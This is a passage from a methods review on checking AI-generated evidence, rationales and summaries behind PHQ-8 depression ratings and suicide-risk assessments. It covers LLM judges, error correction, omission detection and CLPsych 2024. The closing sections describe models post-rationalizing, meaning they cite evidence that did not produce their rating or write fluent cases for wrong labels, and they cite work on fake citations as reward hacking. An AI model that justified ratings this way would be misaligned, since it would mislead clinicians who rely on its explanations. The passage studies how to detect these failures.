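Experts can read each transcript and mark the turns or phrases that justify each rating. Precision is then the share of cited passages that the experts marked, and recall is the share of marked passages that the model cited. If the experts mark only turn 2 for the sleep item and the model cites turns 1 and 2, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

The score can depend on whether the program compares turn numbers or phrases. "I barely slept" and "one bad night a week" are both in turn 2, and the experts marked the second. A model that cites the first gets full marks if the program compares turn numbers, but zero if it compares phrases.

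Comparing phrases requires a rule for near matches. Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, describe a competition in which systems rate suicide risk in Reddit posts and copy out the supporting phrases. A phrase counts as correct if it contains an expert's phrase or lies inside one, provided the longer phrase is at most three times the length of the shorter. Each phrase can match only once. Their system reached an F1 of 0.761, up from 0.749, mainly by returning fewer phrases per post. The rule allows harmless differences in length, but "feel hopeless" would also match "I don't feel hopeless".

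Experts seldom mark every passage that could justify a rating, so a model's citation of an unmarked passage is worth checking before it is counted as an error.

The terms "recall" and "precision" can mislead, because many studies of citations use them without any reference passages. In *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support their statement at least in part. A judge decides what counts as support, so both measures depend on the judge's accuracy as well as the quality of the citations.

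### Building a judge for the sleep rating

In the invented excerpt, the model rated sleep 3 and cited "I barely slept". A prompted judge can check this in six steps.

1. Turn the rating into a full statement: "This participant had trouble sleeping nearly every day in the past two weeks."
2. Split the statement into its parts. There was a sleep problem, it was the participant's own, it fell within the past two weeks, and it occurred on at least 12 of the 14 days.
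3. Give the judge the codebook rule, including the bands for each score and the fact that sleeping too much also counts.
4. Give it the quotation, with the speaker, the turn number and the turns around it.
5. Require a separate verdict for each part: supported, contradicted or insufficient. For every verdict other than "insufficient", the judge must copy the words it relied on.
6. Have a program combine the verdicts into a grade.

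The first step matters because a judge cannot test "sleep = 3" without interpreting it. *Understanding before verifying* applies the same idea to research papers, where a claim often makes sense only with the sentences around it. Its system rewrites each claim in three stages before looking for evidence.

Splitting a statement lets the judge reject one part without rejecting the rest. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits medical answers into single claims for this reason. But Chu and colleagues point out that a model can drop or distort a claim when it does the splitting. PHQ-8 ratings avoid this problem because their parts are always the same, so a fixed template can produce them.

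The codebook rule should cover both what counts and what does not. Li, Li and Gao give their judge a card for each label, with a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and the labels people most often confuse with it. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of 859 online counselling sessions by a different team, Anqi Li and colleagues, in which detailed scoring guidelines raised models' average correlation with human ratings by 23.61%. Those models rated sessions rather than judging evidence, but a judge has to interpret the same codebook.

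*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the prompt for a medical verifier, and several of its instructions suit transcripts. The verifier must use only the supplied text and assess the claim as written, without weakening or strengthening it. It must copy its evidence as one unbroken string, so a program can check its quotations with the usual text search too. The prompt also defines confidence as confidence in the verdict, not in the truth of the claim, so a verifier can be very confident that a quotation fails to support a rating even when the rating is correct.

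With turns 1 to 3 in view, a good judge would return the following verdicts for "I barely slept".

| Part of the statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There was a sleep problem | Supported | "I barely slept" |
| It was the participant's own | Supported | The participant says "I" |
| It fell within the past two weeks | Insufficient | The words refer to last winter |
| It occurred on at least 12 of 14 days | Insufficient | The words give no current frequency |

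The judge should also record "one bad night a week" as counter-evidence.

A program that only counted supported parts would find two out of four and grade this as partial support. That would be too generous, because the rating does not cover sleep problems last winter. The rule for combining verdicts should require support for the problem, the person and the period, and grade the evidence as no support if any of the three fails. If only the frequency is missing, as with "I'm sleeping really badly at the moment", the grade should be partial support.

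In this design, the judge sees the score before the evidence, which may bias it toward agreeing. An alternative is to hide the score and ask the judge which scores the quotation would allow. For "one bad night a week", read in context, the judge should answer 1. For "I barely slept", it should answer that no score follows. The program then compares the judge's answer with the rating.

### How much of the transcript to show

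The judge's verdict depends on how much of the transcript it can see.

| The judge sees | What it can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation alone | Words that do not state the symptom, the period or the frequency | A negation, date or person mentioned just outside the quotation |
| The surrounding turns | That "I barely slept" refers to last winter | A correction half an hour later |
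| The whole transcript | Later corrections and evidence the rater missed | Whether the cited words, rather than others, justify the rating |

Judges that see only the quotation, like those of Windisch et al. and Zhang et al., also reject good evidence whose meaning depends on the interviewer's question, such as "one bad night a week" or a plain "yes".

Giving the judge the whole transcript causes the opposite problem. Suppose the participant says at the end of the interview, "Actually, no, I've been awake every night this past fortnight." The judge may mark the rating of 3 as supported, but the support comes from this statement and not from the cited quotation, "I barely slept". The right correction is to keep the score and replace the quotation, which a single verdict on the whole transcript cannot show.

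How much a judge benefits from context depends on the material. In *BioACE*, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had models judge whether abstracts supported sentences from biomedical answers. The best model not trained for the task, Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 76.6 with the whole abstract and 77.1 with only the most similar sentence. This result is unlikely to transfer to interviews, because sentences in abstracts are written to be understood on their own, while an interview answer often depends on the question for much of its meaning.

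A judge that cannot check the source can give misleading scores. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), several models scored how verifiable medical answers were without seeing whether the references existed. Their agreement was slightly below chance (Krippendorff's alpha −0.09), and they scored how well-referenced the text looked. After the researchers gave them a report on which references were real, average scores for two of the three systems fell to about 1.4, while the third stayed at 4.65. Showing a judge only the rating and the model's explanation, without the transcript, would repeat this mistake. The judge should also receive the results of the text search, which show whether each quotation is genuine.

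The simplest solution is to run two checks. In one, the judge reads the quotation and its surrounding turns and decides whether they justify the rating. In the other, it reads the whole transcript and looks only for passages that count against the rating.

### Searching for counter-evidence

Chu and colleagues built a program called eTracer for this kind of search. It compares every sentence of an answer with every sentence of the sources and labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. For a PHQ-8 assessment, the labels could be laid out in a grid, with a row for each statement behind the eight ratings and a column for each of the participant's sentences. A reader could then use the sleep row to find every sentence that supports or contradicts the statement about sleep.

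The program reads the whole answer and all the sources at once. To test whether this helps, Chu and colleagues trained a second version on the same data but gave it only one pair of sentences at a time. The two versions had similar F1 scores on supporting sentences, 75.6 and 72.3. On contradictions, the full version scored 89.2 and the pair-by-pair version scored 70.0.

Every model was worse at detecting contradictions that require some inference. An explicit contradiction changes a word or adds a "not". An implicit one describes something that cannot be true at the same time, as when a participant whose high score indicates poor sleep mentions getting a solid eight hours since leaving the night shift. With seven worked examples, GPT-4o had an F1 of 89.5 on explicit contradictions and 61.5 on implicit ones, while eTracer scored 95.2 and 85.4. Without examples, GPT-4o missed about half of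 all contradictions.

How well eTracer's advantage would carry over to real conversations is uncertain. The contradictions that people had written for the dataset stood in separate documents among the sources, so eTracer may partly have learned to recognise added text. When Chu and colleagues shuffled the source sentences, its F1 on contradictions fell by about 19 points, to the level of the pair-by-pair version. They attribute the drop to lost relations between sentences, but reliance on recognising added text could also explain it. More reassuringly, eTracer found 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in the test set, while the pair-by-pair version found one, though none of the material came from clinical conversations.

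Length is another obstacle, because eTracer can process only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and an hour's interview can exceed that. Chu and colleagues split longer sources at document boundaries. An interview has no such boundaries, and a split could separate "I've been down every day" from the retraction half an hour later. Including the rating statement with every section would help, because the program could still compare the retraction with the rating.

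Fu and colleagues use three roles to check observations in EDA, their system for assessing depression from video. The Support role checks whether a clip shows a behaviour such as a long pause or a lowered head. The Counter role then looks at up to three seconds on either side, compares the behaviour with the person's usual manner, and considers whether a measurement error could explain it. The Evidence role reads both reports and admits or blocks the observation. If the Counter role can't run for technical reasons, the system records its review as unavailable and does not count this against the observation.

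The final version of EDA leaves out the Counter and Evidence roles. Without them, the share of observations it kept rose from 76.4% to 77.6% on one collection of videos and from 45.9% to 53.3% on the other. The F1 for detecting depression rose by 0.12 and 0.25 points. These F1 gains are too small to show that looking for counter-evidence does harm. F1 also measures only the accuracy of the final label, and Fu and colleagues state that the gains do not show which version keeps the more reliable evidence.

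EDA's most prominent figure, 91.02%, measures how often the system's labels for audio and visual behaviour matched those of human annotators on shared three-second segments. It does not measure the accuracy of the system's evidence in general, because it excludes quotations. The text component collects passages for and against each symptom, and the published cases show why that is useful. In one, a remark about losing interest turned out to concern a particular game. But Fu and colleagues give no error rate for these passages.

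Automated judges are generally worse at noticing what is missing than at checking what is there. In work reviewed by Genovese and colleagues, Diekmann and colleagues had five open models judge answers to patients' questions. The models matched the clinicians' verdict 97.6% of the time on scientific consensus but only 68.2% on missing content. When a model lists no counter-evidence, that is therefore weak evidence that the transcript contains none.

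### Agreement with experts

The best-known medical judge is the GPT-4 checker in SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used to test whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of three American physicians 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with each other less often, according to *Generating Medical Errors*, the team's article for Stanford's AI institute.

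That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it is what one would expect from a judge about as accurate as a single doctor, though that is still a useful standard. Suppose each doctor is right 90% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. Two doctors will then agree on 82% of the statements. The majority of three will be right on 97%, so a judge as accurate as one doctor would match the consensus on 88%.

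Wang, Tan and colleagues compared several judges with medical doctors. The table gives Cohen's kappa for deciding whether all the citations together fully support a statement and for deciding whether a single citation helps support it.

| Judge | All citations together | Single citation |
|---|---|---|
| SciFive-MedNLI, a medical entailment model | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
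| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| The experts with one another | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Training on medical text did not make the entailment model a good judge, and two small general models did better than GPT-4o. Wang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the small models may have seen more medical literature, but they could not check this. They describe the best judges as correlating well with experts, although on the first task the correlation was about 0.2 below the experts' agreement with each other. All these models are now old. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a judge that reached a kappa above 0.8 with each of two annotators, on a different task and a small sample.

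*BioACE* is less encouraging about whether judges can compare systems. Gupta and colleagues ranked 30 answer-generating systems by citation quality, once with automated labels and once with experts' labels. The two rankings correlated poorly, even though the best judge, a trained version of Llama 3.3, had an F1 of 78.7. When most citations are supported, a judge can have a high F1 without catching any unsupported ones. If two-thirds are supported, for example, a judge that accepts every citation has an F1 of 80. Studies should therefore also report how many of the unsupported citations the judge catches.

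Automated judges agree with clinicians more on some texts than on others. Genovese and colleagues report that VeriFact's best configuration agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences. But the agreement tables in *VeriFact* include figures of only 68% to 70% for single claims from clinician-written summaries when the system retrieved five facts from the record. Retrieving more facts improved agreement. Agreement on these summaries is lower partly because clinicians mention things they know about a patient that nobody entered in the record, and the judge marks these as unsupported.

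None of these studies tested judges on quotations from clinical interviews. Their figures apply to written medical text, so a project that rates interviews has to measure how well its own judge performs on interview quotations.

### Errors that rater and judge share

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the rater, but both may misread the same negations and everyday idioms. A participant who says "I can't say I've been sleeping badly" is denying a problem, but the sentence contains "can't" and "sleeping badly". "Not too bad" can mean "fine" or be a polite way to avoid the question. Someone who has been "climbing the walls" may be restless, bored or furious. Clinical notes use other conventions, such as "denies low mood", so training on notes gives a model few examples of how patients talk.

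Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones, even when human readers preferred the human-written summaries. Quotations limit this effect because they are in the participant's own words. But the model writes the explanation itself, and a fluent account of why "I barely slept" shows severe insomnia could sway a judge. Leaving the explanation out of the judge's prompt removes that influence.

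Qian and colleagues compared a model's checks of its own work with checks by two other models. Llama 3 8B answered 200 questions, and one of three verifiers decided which sentences to keep. Citation F1 was 73.0 when Llama checked its own answers, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with an entailment classifier. Llama's lower score could reflect a preference for its own text, but it may also be a poor verifier of any text. Citation F1 may also favour the classifier, since researchers usually compute it with a model of the same type.

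In the cancer-trial study by Windisch and colleagues, Claude was no more lenient than Gemini when it judged its own quotations, but more of the labels it accepted were wrong. When judging, it seems to have missed some of the errors it had made as a rater.

A judge from another developer reduces the risk, but models trained on similar text can still misread the same sentence. Panels of several models have given mixed results. On trivia questions, Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 alone did (kappa 0.906 against 0.841). On summaries of patient records, Croxford and colleagues got better results from single judges that reasoned step by step than from panels. Genovese and colleagues cover both studies.

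Researchers can test a judge directly by planting errors. They can take quotations that people have confirmed as good evidence, then alter the surrounding turns so that the symptom belongs to the patient's sister, ended last year or never occurred. They can then measure the share of each type of change that the judge catches. Xu and colleagues' judges caught at most 28% of such changes, so this test can reveal a weakness that a high overall agreement rate does not show.

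### Correcting a support rate for judge error

Researchers can correct the support rate calculated from a judge's verdicts if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of supported quotations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported quotations that it rejects. Because "supported" is the positive result, specificity is the same as recall for unsupported quotations.

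The judge accepts most of the good quotations and, by mistake, some of the bad ones. If s is the true share with support and q is the share the judge accepts, then:

q = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for s gives:

s = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 accepts 80% of the quotations. The estimated share of quotations that actually support their ratings is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%.

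Out of 100 quotations, about 77 then have support and 23 do not. The judge accepts 73 of the 77 and 7 of the 23, or 80 in total. The corrected rate is only three points lower because the 4 supported quotations the judge rejects offset most of the 7 unsupported ones it accepts. But the correction does not show which judgments are wrong. About one in eleven accepted quotations still lacks support, and about one in five rejected quotations has it.

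The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on these quotations as on the ones used to estimate those rates. These rates may change with the rating model, the codebook, the prompt or the kind of interview. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. Its pipeline checked whether citations referred to real works, and it accepted every citation that an automated verifier classified as real. The researchers had validated that step on earlier data, but it failed on the new collection.

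The judge's error rates may also differ between the models being compared. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the quotations from each of two raters. Its specificity is 0.70 for the first rater, so the corrected share is 76.9%. The second rater is the same model as the judge, and the judge misses more of this rater's errors, so its specificity is only 0.50. The corrected share for the second rater is 0.30 / 0.45, or 66.7%, about ten points lower than for the first.

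The calculation also treats the human verdicts as correct and the two error rates as exact, but both rates are estimated from a limited sample. If researchers estimated the specificity of 0.70 from 30 unsupported quotations, of which the judge rejected 21, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.83. Across that range, the corrected share varies from 68% to 81%, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity. Unsupported quotations are often scarce, so the specificity is usually less certain than the sensitivity.

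Sensitivity and specificity must also add up to more than 1, since otherwise the judge does no better than chance. If the sum is barely above 1, small errors in either produce large errors in the estimate. An estimate below 0 or above 1 suggests that the error rates do not fit the data. For example, a judge with a specificity of 0.70 should accept at least 30% of quotations even if all of them are bad. If it accepts only 25%, the formula gives −7.7%, and the judge's error rates should be measured again on the current transcripts.

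## Checking summaries and written rationales

Many models justify a rating in their own words, with or without quotations. A text search can't check such a summary, because its sentences don't appear in the transcript.

One sentence can also mix true and invented details, and a single verdict on the whole text can hide the invented ones. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a judge model called a mental-health chatbot's reply "mostly accurate", even though it began "As a licensed mental health professional".

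A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, "The participant barely slept last winter and is tired" is true of the invented excerpt, but it leaves out that the participant now has only about one bad night a week.

A check of a summary therefore takes four steps.

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Find the passages of the transcript that bear on each claim.
3. Judge each claim against those passages, as in the previous section.
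4. Search the transcript for important passages that the summary leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose a model explains its ratings of the invented excerpt like this: "She reports severe insomnia and hopelessness. Fatigue is also present." The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, so the checker should read each claim as referring to that period.

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
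| The participant has some trouble sleeping | "maybe one bad night a week" (turn 2) | Supported |
| The trouble amounts to severe insomnia | "Last winter, yeah, I barely slept. These days it's maybe one bad night a week." (turn 2) | Contradicted: true only of last winter |
| The participant feels hopeless | "My sister's the one who feels hopeless" (turn 4) | Contradicted: the hopelessness is the sister's |
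| The participant is tired | "I'm mostly just tired" (turn 4) | Supported |

The first sentence contains both failures and a true claim. The word "She" is also a claim about the participant's sex, which the excerpt doesn't give. The model either took it from somewhere else or applied the sister's sex to the participant.

In the fourth step, the checker lists the facts the transcript establishes and looks for each one in the summary. The summary leaves out that the bad sleep was last winter and that it now happens about once a week. It also omits that the participant, when asked about mood, mentioned tiredness and reported no low mood. The first two omissions affect the sleep rating, and the third affects the mood rating.

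Deleting the false claims would not repair the summary. The remaining text, "She reports some trouble sleeping. Fatigue is also present", passes the third step apart from the pronoun, but it omits how often the symptoms occur, so a reader could not tell whether the sleep score should be 1 or 3.

### Splitting a summary and finding the passages

*VeriFact* tested claim splitting on a large scale, using hospital-stay summaries for 100 patients from an American intensive-care database. Each patient had two summaries, one by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama also split the summaries into claims, and a search program retrieved up to 50 related facts from the patient's record for each claim. Llama then judged each claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covered both contradictions and partial support.

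Splitting produced about 2.2 claims per sentence and made the checkers' task clearer. They could not judge 19.8% of the sentences in clinicians' summaries true or false, mostly because the sentences were fragments or too vague. For the extracted claims, that figure was only 0.4%. Clinicians also agreed with one another more often about claims than about whole sentences (88.5% versus 84.7% for the model's summaries, and 73.3% versus 66.6% for clinicians' summaries).

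Most of that agreement was on supported claims. Agreement was only 34.0% among claims from the model's summaries that at least one of three clinicians marked "not supported". If two clinicians accept a claim and the third rejects it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. The observed agreement is close to that, which suggests that the clinicians seldom rejected a claim unanimously.

Splitting a summary into claims can also introduce errors. One of the summaries listed several tests and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model extracted the nonsensical claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no sign of an infection around the eyes. The same could happen with an interview summary. From "Sleep and appetite got worse after the move and the new tablets", a model might extract the claim that the tablets affected the participant's appetite, when the participant had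 linked them only to sleep. The checker should therefore keep the original sentence beside each claim.

Mani, Liang and Lipton (2024) point out in *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs* that a human checker may take longer to find the right passage than to judge it. They work at Abridge, a company that generates clinical notes from recorded visits. They trained small models to find these passages, using 6,862 real visits in which annotators had linked every sentence of the note to the conversation. People found the best model's passages satisfactory for 96.4% of the test sentences, and for 84.8% after the researchers had dropped and reordered words in those sentences.

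All these sentences had supporting passages that a search could find. To catch a false claim, the search must return the passage that contradicts it. For "hopelessness", that passage is turn 4, including the words about the sister.

### Searching for omissions

*VeriFact* checks only what a summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions. Judge models can be told to look for omissions, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do this poorly.

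Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes from 112 consultations. Each pair contained a note that their checks found accurate and complete, and a copy with one fact removed (293 pairs) or with something added or altered (202 pairs). They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

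Judges do worse when they are given a single note with nothing to compare it with, as happens in practice. The best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones. Telling a judge to check completeness as well as accuracy made it flag more notes of both kinds.

Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing to look up. Their remedy is to have a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contains each one. For the sleep rating, the judge would check whether the summary states that the participant now has about one bad night a week.

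This worked better, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of those notes and 2.7% of the sound ones. The better method, a single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure and gave it room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Fox and colleagues chose these two thresholds after seeing the results, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

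The list must also leave out trivial facts. A cruder version that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because no real note contains everything that was said.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026; not the Lin of the PHQ-8 study) uses clinicians' past decisions to determine which facts matter. It trains a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences of the record a clinician would include in the summary. For a new stay, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks which of them the summary leaves out.

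Two physicians reviewed the system's ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one physician confirmed 56.4% of them as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged importance instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Nobody searched the full records for other omissions, so the study does not show how many the system missed.

A project that rates transcripts has no such archive to learn from, but it has a codebook. For a PHQ-8 item, the important passages are those that bear on whether the participant had the problem, when, and on how many days. They include passages that count against the rating. The list of facts can therefore be short, and people can agree on it before any model runs.

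### Error rates in clinical notes

Researchers have measured errors in model-written medical notes far more often than in rationales for ratings. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies with human reviewers. In it, GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 mock primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, according to the study's 2024 preprint, and the first prompts came from the company's own product.

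Two doctors read every note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and a transcript sentence as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
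| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The percentages make this gap look smaller because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more often major than omissions were (44% against 16.7%), but the notes still had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

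Even a low rate of hallucination per sentence can mean that many notes contain errors. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. Lin and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department summaries in which 42% had a hallucination. Much of the gap between that figure and the per-sentence rate of 1.47% comes from counting summaries rather than sentences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing the unit each one uses.

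A revised prompt required the model to include all important negations, such as "no fever", and to write "unknown" where the transcript had no information. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 with an earlier prompt to 10 with the revised one, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1.

In another set-up, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript, then wrote the note from them. These notes had 25 major hallucinations, up from 4 in the same earlier version, and 47 major omissions, up from 24. Listing facts therefore seems safer for checking a finished summary than for writing one, at least with this 2023 model.

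An automated check can produce a similarly low rate on much weaker evidence. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn 327 dictated nursing entries into structured notes. GPT-4o then split the notes into claims and checked each one against a human transcript, which gave a hallucination rate of 2.51%. Because GPT-4o was judging its own notes, it may have missed its own misreadings. The measure also ignores omissions, so a note containing only one true claim would score perfectly.

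None of these rates carries over to written rationales. A clinical note should cover everything that matters for the patient's care, while a rationale needs to cover only what bears on one rating but also has to justify that rating. "Fatigue is also present" would be acceptable in a note, but it doesn't justify a tiredness score of 2, although it is true, because it doesn't give the number of days. When a summary is used as a rationale, the checker therefore has to ask whether it is enough to justify the rating, as well as whether it is true and leaves out nothing important.

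*VeriFact* also checks claims against a different source, hospital records, which run to hundreds of documents. It has to search them for relevant facts and may miss some, while most interviews are short enough to search in full. A claim missing from a patient's record may still be correct, but a claim in a rationale for a transcript rating is unsupported by definition if it is missing from the transcript.

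### CLPsych 2024

The best-known attempt to score written justifications in mental health predates these studies. CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs competitions in which teams work on the same data. *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition on evidence for suicide risk.

The data were 162 posts by 125 users of a Reddit forum on suicide. Experts had rated 13 of the users at low risk, 74 at moderate and 38 at high. Each system received a user's posts and risk level, and had to highlight the phrases that supported the level and summarize the evidence in at most 300 tokens. The data agreement prohibited sending posts to outside companies, so the teams ran open models on their own machines. About half of the models were small, with seven billion parameters or fewer.

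Two graduate students in clinical psychology wrote the reference highlights and summaries. They also knew the risk level, and their task was to find support for it.

To score a summary, the organisers compared each of its sentences with each sentence of the reference summary. An entailment classifier estimated the probability p that the reference sentence contradicted the submitted one. From these probabilities they calculated two measures:

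consistency = the average of (1 − p) over all pairs of sentences

contradiction = the average, over the submitted sentences, of each sentence's highest p

Suppose a submitted summary has five sentences and the reference has ten. One submitted sentence states that the user has no plan, and one reference sentence describes a plan, so p is 0.95 for that pair. p is 0.01 for each of the other 49 pairs. Consistency is 1 − (0.95 + 49 × 0.01) / 50 = 0.971, and contradiction is (0.95 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.198.

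The fourteen teams' average consistency scores ranged from 0.873 to 0.979, so a text scoring 0.971 would have ranked seventh despite a grave error in one sentence out of five. Its contradiction score would have been the third worst. A single false statement barely changes the consistency score, which averages over all pairs, so the contradiction score, which uses the highest value for each sentence, is more useful.

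Both measures also have a flaw that doesn't come from averaging. They compare the summary only with the reference, not with the posts, so an invented detail doesn't lower the score if the reference doesn't mention it. Omissions don't lower the score either. A one-line summary that only repeated the given risk level would probably have scored very well.

Some systems began their summaries by stating the risk level. In *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, Blanco-Cuaresma (2024) supplied this first sentence for every summary and let the model continue. This system ranked second of the fourteen on consistency.

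A reference summary is an uncertain standard. Fox and colleagues compared 53 clinician-written notes with the consultations they described and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note. Their criteria were strict, because a good note may leave out much of what was said. Even so, a summary that differs from the reference may be more accurate than the reference.

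### Evidence written to fit a given label

A model that is given the label in advance may look for evidence that fits it. In the invented excerpt, turn 2 contains both "I barely slept" and "one bad night a week". The model can cite the first to support a sleep rating of 3 or the second to support a rating of 1.

Several CLPsych systems show this pressure. *Integrating Supervised Extractive and Generative Language Models for Suicide Risk Evidence Summarization* (Tanaka and Fukazawa, 2024) describes the system that found the most reference highlights. When its other methods found too little, it prompted a language model with "The text below implies a risk of suicide" and asked for the phrases indicating the risk. The weaker highlights included "I'm not about to commit suicide" and a remark about a friend's attempt.

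The authors attribute these errors to a classifier trained with keywords. The classifier's counts also determined whether the summary stated that the user had made one, several or "lots of" posts implying suicide, so a denial could be counted as evidence of risk.

The wording of the prompt also affected which evidence a model chose. Jeon, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, told a model to act as a psychologist, a counsellor or a psychiatrist. In their examples, the psychologist picked out negative remarks about the self, the counsellor picked out break-ups, and the psychiatrist picked out symptoms and a history of abuse. All three sets of evidence could justify the same risk level. The model's summaries also contained misreadings. When one user recalled trying to hang themselves and wished "to do it now", the model took this as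 a wish for success and reported a lack of confidence in achievements.

Across all the submissions, summaries were less consistent with the reference for users at lower risk. Blanco-Cuaresma's best-ranked model by contradiction had a contradiction score of 0.045 for high-risk users and 0.178 for low-risk users. Chim and colleagues suggest that signs of lower risk are subtler and that protective factors, such as a supportive family, are harder to describe. The only example in Blanco-Cuaresma's prompt was of a high-risk user, which may also have contributed. Another possible reason is that justifying a low rating means explaining why the risk is not higher, and a system that searches for signs of danger collects the wrong evidence for that. The data included only 13 low-risk users, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

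The most serious consequence of this design could not appear in the competition, because experts had assigned every label. A model that rates a transcript and then writes its rationale is in much the same position as these systems, except that its label may be wrong, and it can then write an equally fluent case for the wrong rating. Chim and colleagues caution that neither the highlights nor the summaries are explanations of suicide risk.

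Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting the evidence before rating the item. One model, which does not know the rating, gathers every passage that bears on the item, for and against. A second model or a person then rates the item from those passages and the surrounding turns. This works better for items that depend on particular statements than for ratings of a whole session.

Researchers can also test a system by deliberately giving it wrong scores. They supply the same transcript several times with a different score each time, and ask the system to either justify the score or answer "the transcript does not support this score". A system that justifies a 3 for sleep as readily as a 1 will also justify its own mistakes, so its rationales will not help a reader spot them.

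## Whether the cited evidence produced the rating

A system that can justify any score may have produced its score for reasons that its justification leaves out. In the opening section's example, the model that rated sleep 3 may have relied on "I barely slept" or on the interviewer's "most nights". It may also have given a high score because the person seemed unhappy overall, then selected a line about sleep to match.

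Faithfulness requires that the cited evidence led the model to its rating, and doesn't depend on whether the evidence supports that rating. If a model gave a 3 because of "I barely slept", its citation of that quotation is faithful, even though the quotation doesn't support a 3. If a model gave a 1 because most people sleep fairly well, and only then found "one bad night a week", the quotation supports the rating but the citation is not faithful.

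Some studies use "faithfulness" differently. Loweimi and colleagues say they tested "evidence faithfulness", but they measured whether the cited keywords occur in the transcript. A more relevant result is that pairs of models produced scores with correlations as high as 0.87, yet any two models shared only 7% to 25% of their keywords on average. Either the models reached similar scores from different words, or they reached the scores some other way and then picked words to match. They recommend trusting only keywords that recur across models or runs, which is a sensible precaution, although two models can also pick the same obvious phrase after the fact.

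### Citation after the fact

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems retrieve documents and answer questions from them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that such a system can cite a document correctly without having used it to produce the answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then scan the documents and cite one that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a faithful citation as one where the document was available to the model, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For ratings, it is clearer to test support separately from causal effect.

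Some programs obtain the score first and request a quotation in a separate step, so the quotation cannot have influenced the score.

Wallat and colleagues looked for the problem in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and that writes its answers and citations together. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor Penguin", added each phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated passage is not evidence, so a model that cites that passage is probably matching words.

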